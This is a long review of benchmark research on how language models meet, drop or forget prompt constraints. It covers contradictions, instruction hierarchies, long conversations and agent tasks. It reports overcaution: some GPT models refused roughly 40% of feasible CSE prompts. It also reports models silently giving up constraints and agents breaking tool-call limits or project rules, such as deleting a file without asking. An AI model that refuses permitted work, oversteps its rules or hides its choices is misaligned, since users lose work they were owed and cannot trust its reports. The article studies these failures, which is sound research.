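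The semantic prohibition is better evidence that models struggle with prohibitions. Every model used words such as "best" and "greatest" in at least 21% of its responses, and every model did worse on this rule than on supporting its claims. But superlatives are common in marketing, so writing in the usual style for the task would break the rule. The rule also allows superlatives with a cited source, which makes it harder both to follow and to judge, and the judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small model. Every model complied at least 99% of the time with another prohibition in the same test, on internal contradictions.

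COMPLEXIF gives a similar example. The system prompt told the model to act as a social media adviser whose knowledge ended in early 2023, and to admit this, without naming an exact date, if anyone asked about later trends. When the user asked which hashtags were popular in June 2024, Gemini 3.1 Pro presented its advice as current. It followed another rule in the same prompt, never to disparage competitors, but nothing in the conversation encouraged it to break that rule.

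These results suggest that models find a prohibition hard to follow when the task would otherwise lead them to break it. For semantic prohibitions, the only evidence is one benchmark and a single example. A proper test would give models the same tasks with and without the ban and measure how much the ban changes their responses.

### Position and pairs

Purpura and colleagues also report that compliance depends on a constraint's position in the list. Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 followed early constraints more reliably, while Mixtral, Gemini and Claude did better on later ones.

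Their method can produce the first of these patterns by itself. They calculate compliance at position *p* from all prompts with at least *p* constraints, so the figure for position 1 includes prompts with a single constraint, while the figure for position 20 comes only from prompts with 20. A model that follows a smaller share of constraints in long lists will seem to comply less at later positions even if order has no effect. This can't explain the opposite pattern in Claude and Gemini. But both models show a jump at position 19 and a sharp drop at position 20, where only about 200 prompts remain, so chance may play a part.

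CSE avoids the problem by comparing positions only among prompts of the same length, and finds that position has almost no effect. Vasileva mentions that *Order Matters* (Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured differences of up to 25% between orderings, so the question is still open. The two benchmarks also test different kinds of constraint.

The pairwise results are mixed as well. The most convincing conflict is between using given keywords and reaching a score of 70 to 80 on the Flesch Reading Ease scale, with correlations of −0.28 for Llama 3.3 70B and −0.32 for Mixtral. The formula for the scale shows why:

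score = 206.8 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

In a 100-word text, each extra syllable lowers the readability score by 0.85 points. Five keywords that each add three syllables therefore lower it by almost 13 points, which is more than the width of the permitted range. A model can compensate by using shorter words elsewhere, but it has to track the average across the whole text. The seven models met this constraint between 42% and 81% of the time.

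Other correlations rest on a few failures. DeepSeek-R1 8B broke the constraints requiring a clear purpose and unambiguous language in only two or three of roughly 2,000 responses each, but Purpura and colleagues take the 0.87 correlation between them as a sign that the model links the two.

### Which results recur

Exact word counts are the most persistent weakness. They were among the worst constraint types for the 2024 models tested in CFBench and for the 2026 models tested in CSE, although the two benchmarks use different languages and checks. Models also did poorly on sentence counts in CFBench, whose requests have four constraints on average, but in CSE models do poorly on sentence counts only when these are combined with other constraints.

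Models also score high on tone, audience and similar constraints in CFBench, COMPLEXIF and the benchmark by Purpura and colleagues. All three use judge models to score these constraints, and judge models tend to mark constraints as met too readily. The ranking of constraint types is probably right, but the true success rates may be lower.

Models differ in how well they handle lists in both LIFT and Purpura's benchmark, although the two test different models and use different checks. Models also have trouble with rules that apply to every word in CSE, and they score lower on whole documents in LIFT. These two results are not the same, but both would be expected if each additional stretch of text gives a model another chance to fail.

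Three of these findings come from a single benchmark each, and from models that are now at least a year old: the difficulty with superlatives, the advantage of late positions for Claude and Gemini, and the larger effect of a long path than of an additional constraint. COMPLEXIF's low scores for the sentence family are more recent, but they also depend on one set of constraints. Developers should test a constraint on the model they intend to use before relying on any of these results.

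## What do models do when constraints contradict each other?

Models scored low on CFBench's contradictory constraints, such as a request for a five-character quatrain of 1,000 words. These scores mean little without a clear standard for a good response to such requests.

### Scoring an impossible request

Suppose the property manager adds that the notice must quote in full the building's standard paragraph on leaks. That paragraph has 90 words, but the notice must stay under 80. The checklist now has six questions, and a response can pass at most five.

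An evaluator can leave the checklist unchanged, or give credit for pointing out the conflict, asking about it, or choosing sensibly between the constraints. The table shows how three responses would fare, assuming the manager would rather shorten the paragraph than exceed the limit.

| Response | Literal checklist | Credit for pointing out the conflict | Credit for asking | Credit for a sensible choice |
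|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortens the paragraph and says nothing | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| Shortens the paragraph and says so | fail | pass | fail | pass |
| Asks which requirement to drop and writes no notice | fail | pass | pass | fail |

Scoring against the literal checklist is the least useful option, because every response fails by ISR. CSR isn't much better, since a short, friendly question passes the items on length, tone and punctuation without containing a notice. Pointing out the conflict is easy to credit, because one checklist item can replace the two that clash, but crediting a sensible choice is harder, because an annotator has to guess which requirement the manager would give up.

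Zhang and colleagues describe one scoring procedure for all ten constraint types in CFBench, and the paper's text gives no separate rule for contradictory constraints. If a checklist only repeats the incompatible demands, no response can get full marks. But the team also says that its checklists define an ideal response, so a checklist could include an item on whether the response points out the contradiction.

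CFBench's low scores on contradictory constraints may show that models overlook contradictions, or only that some items are impossible to pass, and the published results don't settle which. The easy half of the benchmark has 500 requests and 90 contradictory constraints. If each of those 90 belonged to a different request and the checklists required every constraint to be met literally, no model could have an ISR above 82% on that half, yet DeepSeek-R1 scored 87.4% and GPT-4o 86.8%. If the annotators labelled both constraints in each contradictory pair, only 45 requests would be impossible and the ceiling would be 91%.

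Other benchmarks avoid the problem by measuring something other than whether a response met every constraint. CSE excludes its impossible prompts from the main scores and records which constraint each model violates. ConInstruct records whether the response mentions the conflict.

### Finding a conflict when asked

To build ConInstruct, released in November 2025, He et al. wrote 100 plain requests for emails, stories, plans and similar texts, and had GPT-4o add six types of constraint to each. GPT-4o then wrote seven to nine new constraints per request, each contradicting an existing one. Six of the nine conflict types involve two constraints of the same kind, such as two different lengths, and the other three involve different kinds, such as a required phrase that doesn't fit the required style. Human annotators corrected the results. Appending each new constraint separately to its request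 produced 864 requests with one conflict each.

In one example, an email must have exactly five sentences but, according to a later instruction, at least ten. It must also begin with both "I hope this message finds you well" and an apology.

In the first experiment, models only had to identify whether a request contained a conflict. The score is F1, so both missed conflicts and false alarms lower it. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published F1 scores for the nine conflict types.

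| Model | Average F1 | Conflicts found | False alarms per 100 conflict-free requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 91.5% | 92% | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.3% | 99% | 26 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.6% | 86% | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 84.9% | 85% | 13 |

DeepSeek-R1 comes first because it raises few false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misses almost no conflicts, but it also reports one in about a quarter of the requests that have none. Some of those reports may be correct, since each request combines six types of constraint and the annotators could have overlooked a conflict. A model that always reported a conflict would score about 66%, so Llama 3.1 8B, at 65.9%, showed no useful ability to tell requests with conflicts from those without.

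Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 47 of 100 conflicts between a required keyword and a required phrase, and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 found all 100.

Ordinary requests probably contain subtler conflicts than these. The annotators rewrote ambiguous conflicts, such as a length of 150–200 words combined with a demand to be brief, and the new constraint always came at the end, where it is easy to notice. To find the conflict in the manager's request, a model would have to compare the length of the standard paragraph with the limit for the whole notice, which it exceeds.

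### Telling the user

In the second experiment, six models simply answered requests that each contained one to six conflicts. GPT-4o sorted the 3,600 responses by how they handled the conflicts, and its labels matched human labels on 98% of a sample of 400.

In 97.5% of its responses to requests with one or two conflicts, GPT-4o wrote the text without mentioning any conflict. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, but it mentioned a conflict in only 45% of its responses, asking the user what to do in 36% and making a choice and saying so in 9%. Claude models mentioned conflicts more often when requests contained more of them. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rate rose from 32% with one or two conflicts to 64% with five or six. DeepSeek-R1 was the best at finding conflicts but usually didn't mention them.

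He and colleagues conclude that models recognise conflicts but fail to report them. The two experiments don't quite show that, because a model may find a conflict when asked to look for one but not look while writing an email. In a third experiment, which fits this explanation, the team put a prompt before each request telling the model to check for conflicts and ask the user about any it found. The table shows how often four models from 2024 asked for clarification.

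| Model | One conflict, no prompt | One conflict, with prompt | No conflict, with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 96% | 40% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 96% | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 82% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2% | 84% | 22% |

The prompt works, but it also makes the models ask about 22–53% of the requests that contain no conflict. This would be a bigger problem in everyday use than in the experiment, because most requests people write presumably contain no outright contradictions. If 10 requests in 100 contained a contradiction, GPT-4o would ask about nearly all of those 10 but also about 36 of the other 90, so roughly four in five of its questions would be needless.

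Checking for conflicts in a separate step seems to cause fewer false alarms. When GPT-4o only had to answer yes or no, it raised 13 false alarms on 100 conflict-free requests, compared with 40 on the same 100 when the prompt told it to check for conflicts, ask about any it found and otherwise carry out the task. It also found fewer of the real conflicts with the yes-or-no prompt, 85% instead of 96%. DeepSeek-R1 would be a better checker. If 10 out of 100 requests contained conflicts, it would find about nine of them and raise about seven false alarms.

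The newest model in ConInstruct is from September 2025, and the ask-first prompt was tested only on older models. Models released since then may mention conflicts more often or raise fewer false alarms.

### Which constraint models give up

A model that doesn't mention a conflict still has to break at least one of the constraints. In an experiment by He and colleagues, the new constraint came either before or after the one it contradicted, and models were more likely to follow whichever came later. The experiment covered only conflicts between two contents, two keywords or two phrases, which are three of the nine conflict types.

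Following the later constraint is often reasonable, because people correct themselves as they write. But position had almost no effect in CSE, so order may matter mainly when a model can't satisfy both constraints. The two benchmarks also test different constraints, which could explain the difference instead.

CSE includes 444 prompts designed to be impossible to satisfy. In some, two constraints directly contradict each other. For example, one prompt bans the letter "e" but requires the word "telephone". The table shows how often the 15 models satisfied each constraint in five such pairs, and how often they satisfied the same constraint when it was the only one in a prompt.

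| Constraint kept more often | Alone | In conflict | Constraint given up | Alone | In conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Include given words | 98% | 73–100% | Leave out a letter in those words | 47% | 0–7% |
| Use no digits | 99% | 84–91% | Include numbers with a given sum | 49% | 0% |
| Alternate shorter and longer sentences | 87% | 56% | Make each sentence longer than the last | 52% | 7% |
| Begin each sentence with the last word of the one before | 86% | 62% | Use no word twice | 47% | 2% |
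| Solve an ordering puzzle about animals | 65% | 33% | Leave out "r", which is in every animal's name | 47% | 7% |

Vasileva derives three rules from results like these. Models prefer including something concrete to avoiding something abstract, prefer obeying a prohibition to meeting a requirement, and prefer natural sentence patterns to artificial ones. The first two rules conflict, since models break a ban on a letter to include required words but leave out required numbers to obey a ban on digits. A simpler rule fits every row of the table: models keep the constraint they are better at meeting on its own.

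That would also remove the need for Vasileva's explanation of the last two rows, which suggests that models keep the constraint that took more planning, much as people stick with a project they have already paid for. Each row rests on only three prompts, so neither explanation has much support there. In the puzzle prompts, models also failed both constraints at least 60% of the time, which is hard to describe as choosing between them.

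Models still favored required words over a letter ban when the prompt contained two to six other constraints, including the words 82–89% of the time and avoiding the letter 0–4% of the time.

In 389 of the impossible prompts, the conflict comes from a longer list of constraints that can't all be met. Models mostly met the ones that are easy to maintain. They avoided a forbidden word in 90–100% of cases but produced an exact word count in only 2–7%.

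None of these patterns depends on what the user needs. If they hold for the property manager's request, a model would copy the standard paragraph, which is easy, and exceed the word limit, which is hard to meet. That would be the wrong choice if the notice has to fit on a card.

### Refusing requests that are possible

Some models make the opposite mistake and reject requests they could have met. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro failed around four in five of the possible CSE prompts, and about half of those failures were refusals, so they refused roughly 40% of the possible prompts. GPT-5.5 failed far fewer, and only 17% of its failures were refusals, so it refused about 6% of the possible prompts. For the Llama models and Grok 4.1, less than 1% of failures were refusals.

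A low refusal rate is not necessarily good, because a refusal is an obvious failure, while users have to check a written text to find out whether it meets the constraint. When a prompt banned a letter, GPT-5.2 failed 493 times, and 443 of those failures were refusals. Llama 3.1 405B never refused, and all 511 of its failures were texts that contained the letter.

Vasileva suggests that stronger models learn to distinguish impossible requests from difficult ones. The three GPT models fit that idea, but the Llama models, which are weaker than GPT-5.5, refuse even less often than it does. Training evidently affects how readily a model refuses, separately from how well it can judge whether a request is possible.

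Some of the refusals may also have been correct, because CSE's program could miss a conflict among the constraints in a prompt, which can number up to twelve. The program discards combinations that it can show to be incompatible, but it doesn't produce a response that satisfies each remaining combination.

Proving that a request is impossible is also harder than it looks. One of CSE's contradictions requires sentences to alternate in length and also get steadily longer. Six responses met both constraints with only two sentences, the second longer than the first.

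### Conflicts between sources of different authority

The word limit and the standard paragraph both come from the property manager, so only the manager's wishes can settle the conflict. If the 80-word limit instead comes from the chatbot company's system prompt, then under the instruction hierarchy the model should keep to the limit without asking the manager, though it can still explain why the paragraph is shorter. This hierarchy is the order of priority that developers usually train models to follow. It puts the system prompt above the user's message, and the user's message above text from tools, such as a web page the model has opened.

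An AI agent may receive instructions from many more sources, including project files, other agents and several people with different roles. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, tested whether models can resolve conflicts among up to 12 levels of authority. In their benchmark, ManyIH-Bench, each instruction is labeled with a number, and the model is told to follow the lower-numbered instruction when two conflict. For example, if a level 7 instruction in a coding task requires two-space indentation and a level 3 instruction requires tabs, the model must use tabs.

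The 853 tasks are split almost evenly between coding and general instruction following. A coding task has 12 style instructions, and the model must follow six of them on average, because instructions of higher authority override the rest. The model passes a task only if it follows every instruction that applies and, in coding tasks, the program also works.

| Model | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.7% |
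| GPT-5.4 | 39.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 34.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.3% |

The paper contrasts GPT-5.4's score of 39.4% with the more than 99% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 on tests with two levels of authority, and concludes that handling many levels is a different ability from handling two. The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the general tasks have almost 13 applicable instructions on average. A model with an independent 93% chance of following each one would pass only about 40% of such tasks, even if it never confused two levels. The scoring is also imperfect, although the team estimates that a model could score at least about 80%.

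A second experiment gives better evidence that the conflicts themselves cause failures. The team made three versions of the coding tasks, each with the same number of applicable instructions. The first had six levels and no conflicts, the second eight levels and four conflicts, and the third 12 levels and up to 11 conflicts. Accuracy fell between the first and third versions for every model, by 6.8 points for Qwen3.5 9B and 24.1 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Levels, conflicts and the total number of instructions all rose together, so the experiment can't show which matters most.

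More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 considerably. Its score on the coding tasks rose from 15.5% with no reasoning to 60.9% at the highest setting tested.

Results also depend on how a prompt expresses authority, although they shouldn't. Replacing the ranks with scores, so that the higher number won, lowered GPT-5.4's result on the coding tasks by 8.4 points and Claude Opus 4.6's by 8.0, but raised Qwen3.5 122B's by 5.9. Changing these scores by up to three points without altering their order switched 16.4% of GPT-5.4's tasks between pass and fail, though some of those switches may be ordinary variation between runs.

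ManyIH-Bench specifies which instructions take priority, but *OctoBench* includes 32 conflict tasks that leave this unstated, to test which source coding agents follow by default. Each task has one contradiction between two of three sources: the user's request, the system prompt and the project's instruction files. All eight models followed the user over the project files in at least two thirds of cases, and the system prompt over the project files in at least 61%.

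When the user and the system prompt conflicted, models did not consistently follow either one. Gemini 3 Pro followed the user in 39.6% of cases and Doubao-Seed-1.8 in 64.0%, with the other six in between. The differences between models are uncertain because there were so few tasks. But all eight fell well short of the usual hierarchy, which requires always following the system prompt. A developer who needs a rule to override users' requests should therefore test it against requests that contradict it.

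### When asking is better than choosing

He and colleagues consider asking the best response to a conflict, because it leaves the decision to the user. That is too general. Let *p* be the chance that the model would give up the wrong constraint, *L* the cost of that mistake, and *q* the cost to the user of answering a question. Asking is then better than choosing if

*p* × *L* > *q*

For a short notice that the manager will read before sending, *L* is small as long as the response states how the conflict was handled. If the manager dislikes the shortened paragraph, one more message fixes it, which is about as much work as answering a question, and if the manager likes it, no further message is needed. The model should therefore write the notice and add a line about the conflict. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this in only 9% of its ConInstruct responses and asked a clarifying question about four times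 as often.

If the model shortens the paragraph without saying so, the manager may not notice until a tenant asks about leaks. Finding out late makes *L* larger, which is a good reason to object to silent choices in particular.

Asking is better when a mistake would be harmful or hard to undo. Suppose the manager's request gives Tuesday in one sentence and Wednesday in another, and the software sends the notice to 200 tenants as soon as the model has written it. The model has perhaps an even chance of picking the right day, and a notice with the wrong day is worse than no notice. Asking is also better before an agent deletes files or spends money, and before a model writes a long report that would take a lot of work to redo.

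Asking the user to resolve a conflict doesn't help when no one is there to answer. If another program reads the output, even a note about the conflict can break the required format. The developer then has to decide in advance which constraint the model should drop, for instance by stating in the prompt that required text takes precedence over length limits. ManyIH-Bench suggests using few such rules, since models apply them less reliably as the number of conflicts and levels of authority increases.

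## Do models keep to constraints across conversations, rewordings and agent tasks?

Most of the results so far come from single requests in one fixed wording. A property manager is more likely to set a rule once, such as no exclamation marks in notices, and expect the model to follow it for the rest of the conversation. The manager may also word the rule differently next time, or have an agent write the notice, look up the tenants and send it.

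### Conversations of up to 50 turns

In COMPLEXIF, Xu and colleagues found no sign that models lose track of constraints over a conversation. The program-checked conversations have four to ten user messages. The first constraint always comes in the opening message, and the programs check only the final response. The 14 models met constraints about as often in ten-turn conversations as in four-turn ones. They also met constraints from the opening message as often as those stated just before the final response.

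Canaverde and colleagues found a clear decline on SEQUOR, their benchmark from May 2026. It has 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each, in which a simulated user with a particular job and interests asks everyday questions. A judge model scores every response, which passes only if it meets all the constraints in force at that point. The team tested ten open-weight models and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which did best.

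| How the constraints arrive | Average drop in accuracy, turn 1 to turn 50 | Drop for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One in the first turn | 26% | up to 12% |
| Three in the first turn | 38% | 25% |
| One in the first turn, two more at intervals of 5 or 10 turns | 63% | 40% |
| Up to three every few turns, joining or replacing earlier ones | 27% | 9% |

Some of the 63% drop comes from having more constraints to follow rather than from forgetting, because those conversations start with one constraint and end with three. Conversations with three constraints throughout are a fairer comparison. Accuracy fell below theirs as soon as the third constraint was added, so constraints seem harder to keep when they are given one at a time than when they are given together.

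Some of the decline may have occurred because models no longer received the constraint. When a conversation grew too long for a model to read at once, the software gave it only the most recent part. This can't explain the last row of the table, where every constraint in force is at most 15 turns old. The judge also rejected some compliant answers, but that can't explain the last row either, because it should lower the scores at every turn.

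Xu and colleagues note that conversations much longer than theirs may behave differently. Length probably matters, but it can't be the whole explanation. In another part of SEQUOR, a new constraint replaced the old one every five or ten turns. Accuracy returned to its initial level at each replacement and then fell again, often faster than at the start of the conversation. So the models in SEQUOR lost accuracy within a span of turns that COMPLEXIF also covers.

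The earlier replies in COMPLEXIF are fixed text written by GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6, while in SEQUOR each model sees its own earlier replies and may copy a single lapse in later ones. Such copying would also explain the faster decline after a constraint is replaced, when the conversation is already full of replies that don't follow the new constraint.

COMPLEXIF's constraints are also so difficult that models met only 37.5% of them, which makes forgetting hard to detect. If models forgot one constraint in 20, that rate would fall by less than two points, which could easily go unnoticed with about 180 tasks at each conversation length. Lapses were easier to detect in SEQUOR because its models started from high accuracy, at least with one constraint.

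COMPLEXIF tested several leading models, while most of SEQUOR's were smaller open-weight ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's smaller drops suggest that a manager using a strong model will see a smaller decline than SEQUOR's averages, though probably still some in a long conversation.

### When the user runs out of patience

Jia, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *One Battle After Another*, let the model's performance decide how long a conversation lasts. In their benchmark, EvolIF, a simulated user adds, changes and drops constraints, switches topics and returns to old ones. The conversation ends when the model fails three turns in a row, and a turn fails if the response breaks any constraint. (The paper's formula for patience has success and failure the wrong way round, but the text is clear.)

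| Model | Turns before the end | Faultless turns | Longest faultless run | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 14.1 | 8.8 | 66.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.4 | 11.4 | 7.2 | 60.8% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 11.8 | 7.2 | 4.8 | 54.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.6 | 4.6 | 3.4 | 44.4% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 7.9 | 3.9 | 2.8 | 38.6% |

The last column, which Jia and colleagues call a stability score in the 2026 version, is the share of turns without a failure in each conversation, averaged over 150 conversations. It can't reach 100%, because every conversation that runs to its end finishes with three failures. A 19-turn conversation, for example, can score at most 16/19, or 84%.

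GPT-5's failures came in runs. It succeeded on 72.9% of all turns, but on only 29% of turns that followed a failure. If each turn had an independent 72.9% chance of success, three failures in a row would take about 68 turns to occur on average, but GPT-5's conversations lasted only 19 turns.

This is probably because constraints carry over between turns. If the user sets a word count the model can't hit and leaves it in place, the next turn fails for the same reason. EvolIF therefore partly measures how soon the user asks for something the model can't do.

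Jia and colleagues interpret steep losses around turns 4 and 11 as signs that models can no longer track the accumulated constraints. A simpler explanation for the loss at turn 4 is that no conversation can end before the third turn, so every conversation in which the model fails from the start ends at that same point.

### One constraint in different words

In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models follow a word limit equally well when its phrasing changes but the required length and the program's counting method stay the same. They used 100 short questions, each requiring an answer of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. They changed only the sentence that states the length, and each model answered every version three times. The table shows how often the answers had the right length, averaged over eleven models for the main test and nine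 for a follow-up.

| Wording | Main test | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words | 49.5% | 54.9% |
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words | 50.1% | – |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words | 46.9% | – |
| Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words | – | 48.2% |
| Never use more or fewer than N words | 40.8% | – |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words | 39.0% | – |
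| The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N | – | 36.7% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The errors also grew, from an average of 0.7 words with the plain wording to three with the last wording in the table. Human readers broadly agreed on what the instructions required, so ambiguity is unlikely to be the cause.

Negation doesn't explain the pattern, because a clumsy double negative ("Do not fail to") did as well as the plain instruction, while a positive sentence that puts the number at the end lost 18 points. Zhan and colleagues attribute the differences to length, word order and negation together. A simpler rule also fits all the wordings they report: those containing "exactly N words" stayed within seven points of the plain version, and those without it lost at least 8.6. Models may have seen that phrase more often in training.

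The result for "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N" matters most in practice, because people do write instructions like that and few would write "Avoid using any number of words other than eight".

Wording can also change how models rank. With the wording "Use no word count except N", Claude Opus 4.8 fell from first place to fifth, and 24.1% of model pairs swapped order. Some pairs would probably swap if the test were repeated with the same wording, since each score is based on 300 answers and has a margin of error of nearly six points. A 20-point drop in the average, however, is far too large to be due to chance.

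The "avoid" wording also did worst when a keyword had to appear exactly once and when the answer had to have 8–12 words. The effect went in a different direction for a JSON format, so no general correction for wording is possible. The test may overstate the effect for models that reason before they answer. GPT-5.5, for example, ran with reasoning switched off, so it couldn't draft an answer and count the words first.

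### Ten versions of one request

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, tested smaller and more natural changes. Their benchmark, IFEval++, adds nine variants to each of IFEval's 541 prompts. Three reword the prompt, three add a requirement that the scoring program doesn't check, and three change either a number in the constraint or the task itself. For example, one variant changes the length requested for a blog post on sleeping well from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words". A model passes only if it satisfies the original prompt and all nine variants.

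GPT-5 was the most reliable of the 46 models. It passed 95.9% of the original prompts but only 78.4% of the groups of ten. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model, passed 61.6% of the original prompts and 27.9% of the groups.

A model will score lower when it must pass ten times than when it must pass once, even if the prompt doesn't change. Dong and colleagues measured this effect in four models by running each original prompt ten times.

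| Model | Original prompt, once | Original prompt, all ten runs | All ten versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 85.6% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 87.6% | 71.0% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 85.2% | 67.0% | 52.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73.0% | 53.0% | 34.8% |

For Llama 3.3 70B, repetition accounts for 6.5 of the 21.1 points lost, and changes to the prompt account for the other 14.6. For the two Qwen3 models, repetition accounts for more than half of the loss. These splits are approximate because the repeated runs used random sampling and the other tests did not.

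Most of the changes go beyond wording. GPT-5 scored 90.4% when it had to pass the original and the three rewordings. It scored 86.5% when the three added requirements replaced the rewordings, and 88.7% when the changed numbers and tasks did. Rewording therefore lowered GPT-5's score by at most 5.5 points, and part of that drop would have come from having to pass four prompts rather than one.

That drop is much smaller than the ones Zhan and colleagues found, but the constraints also differ. IFEval's constraints are familiar, and GPT-5 meets nearly all of them. Exact word counts are near the limit of what models can do, so a slightly worse wording can turn many passes into failures.

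A score from a single wording is therefore a reasonable guide for easy constraints but a poor one for hard ones. Zhan and colleagues recommend also reporting the average score over several wordings and the score for the worst wording. Across the six wordings in their main test, the average is 42.5% and the lowest score is 28.9%, while a benchmark that used only the plain wording would report 49.5%. The average is less useful to developers whose application always sends the same prompt, and they should test that prompt.

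### Checking everything an agent does

An agent can produce the right result while breaking a rule. Suppose a project's instruction file requires a coding agent to ask before deleting anything, but the agent deletes an old file without asking and the finished program works. A test that only runs the program would count the task as solved.

*OctoBench*, from January 2026, evaluates the whole record of the agent's actions instead:

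1. The agent works on a task in an isolated copy of a software project.
2. A logging program records everything that passes between the agent software and the model, including the commands the model issues.
3. The logs become a single record of the run, with very long outputs cut short.
4. Three judge models use this record to answer each question on the task's checklist, and the benchmark averages their scores.

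The 217 tasks have an average of 33 checklist questions each, covering the user's request, the system prompt, the project's instruction files and the rules for using tools. Some rules apply only in certain situations and don't count towards the score if those situations never arise. An agent could therefore improve its score by avoiding those situations.

The eight models, all from 2025, met between 79.8% and 85.6% of the checklist items (CSR), but only 9.7–28.1% of their runs were faultless (ISR). Claude Opus 4.5 was best on both measures. Most of the gap between the two measures follows from the length of the checklists, though *OctoBench* presents it as evidence that models are fragile over long tasks. If Opus 4.5 had an independent 85.6% chance of meeting each of 33 items, fewer than 1% of its runs would be faultless. The actual figure is 28.1%, so its failures are concentrated in some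 of the tasks. It misses about five items per task on average.

The software that connects a model to the project also affects the results. Opus 4.5 had an ISR of 28.4% with Claude Code, 40.2% with Droid and 20.0% with Kilo. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best with Claude Code (16.7%) and scored only 7.8% with Droid. The overall averages are close to those for Claude Code, so most tasks evidently used it, which makes the figures for the other programs less certain.

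ISR tended to fall as runs grew longer for every model except Opus 4.5. This resembles SEQUOR's result but is weaker evidence of forgetting, because harder tasks probably take more turns and more rules can apply in a longer run.

### Tool use with a check at every step

*CCTU* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses programs instead of judge models to check an agent's behaviour at every step. In each of its 200 tasks, the model has to answer questions using a set of tools, nine on average. The constraints limit how many times it may call the tools, set the order of some calls, or govern the length, format and content of the final answer. If the model breaks a constraint, it receives an explanation of the violation and a request to correct it.

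CCTU's two scores both require correct answers to all the questions. The stricter one, perfect solve rate (PSR), allows no violations at any point, while the other accepts violations that the model later corrects. CFBench's PSR is a different measure. The table shows six of the nine models, with reasoning switched on.

| Model | Solved without any violation | Solved, corrected violations allowed |
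|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 18.2% | 24.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 16.5% | 22.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 34.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.5% | 19.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 18.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 7.7% | 21.3% |

No model exceeded 20% on the strict score, with or without reasoning. A run fails on this score if it breaks a constraint or contains wrong answers. Every model broke at least one constraint in more than half of the tasks, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did so in 86.8%.

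The most common violations were exceeding the limit on total tool calls and leaving required content out of the final answer. Ye and colleagues suspect that training encourages the extra calls by rewarding models for reaching an answer through trial and error.

GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 lead for different reasons. GPT-5.2 breaks fewer constraints than Opus 4.6 but often fails to correct its violations. Opus 4.6 corrects 65.4% of its violations, the highest rate of any model, while o3 corrects only 18.6%.

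The better choice depends on whether anything stops a forbidden action before it takes effect. CCTU's program rejects a tool call made too early, so the model can make the required call and try again. If the property manager's agent has to check the tenant list before sending the notice, Opus 4.6's ability to correct itself is useful when the email system enforces that order. Otherwise, the notice may reach Block C before the agent checks the list, so the strict score is the one that matters.

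## What reduces the failures?

In experiments from 2025 and 2026, training and long reasoning brought the largest gains in meeting constraints. Prompts that ask for a plan had no consistent effect, and retries helped much less than they would if failures were random. Each remedy also tests an explanation of why models miss constraints. Retrying should work if misses are random slips, asking for a plan should help if models start writing without one, and training should help if models have had too little practice with a type of constraint.

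### Why reasoning helps in some tests and hurts in others

Many models can reason before they answer, writing out working notes that the evaluator doesn't score. Xu and colleagues switched reasoning on and off for two open-weight models on the program-checked part of COMPLEXIF. Reasoning raised the ISR of Qwen3.5 27B by 15 points, while moving from the 4B model to the 27B one without reasoning added only about seven. Reasoning also increased the two models' output from about 700 tokens per response to 5,300–6,100.

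He et al. also found gains from reasoning on AdvancedIF, though Gemini 3 Pro gained almost nothing. However, *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) found that reasoning lowered the IFEval scores of all five Qwen3 models tested. The table shows ISR.

| Test | Model | Little or no reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPLEXIF | Qwen3.5 27B | 22.3% | 37.6% |
| COMPLEXIF | Qwen3.5 9B | 16.0% | 28.0% |
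| COMPLEXIF | GPT-OSS 120B | 12.7% | 23.1% |
| AdvancedIF | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.9% | 68.4% |
| AdvancedIF | Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.2% | 63.8% |
| AdvancedIF | GPT-5 | 75.5% | 77.9% |
| AdvancedIF | Gemini 3 Pro | 74.5% | 74.7% |
| IFEval | Qwen3 14B | 76.5% | 76.0% |
| IFEval | Qwen3 32B | 76.2% | 73.9% |
| IFEval | Qwen3 1.7B | 62.5% | 59.0% |

The changes on IFEval are small because larger gains and losses mostly cancel out. For Qwen3 14B, reasoning corrected failures on 4.8% of the prompts and caused new ones on 5.4%. Senthil Kumar sorted IFEval's 25 constraint types by how reasoning affected them. Five types that require counting or coordination across the whole answer improved by 5.3 points. Nine types that depend on exact form, where one stray punctuation mark counts as a failure, got worse by 8.5 points. The other 11 showed no stable pattern.

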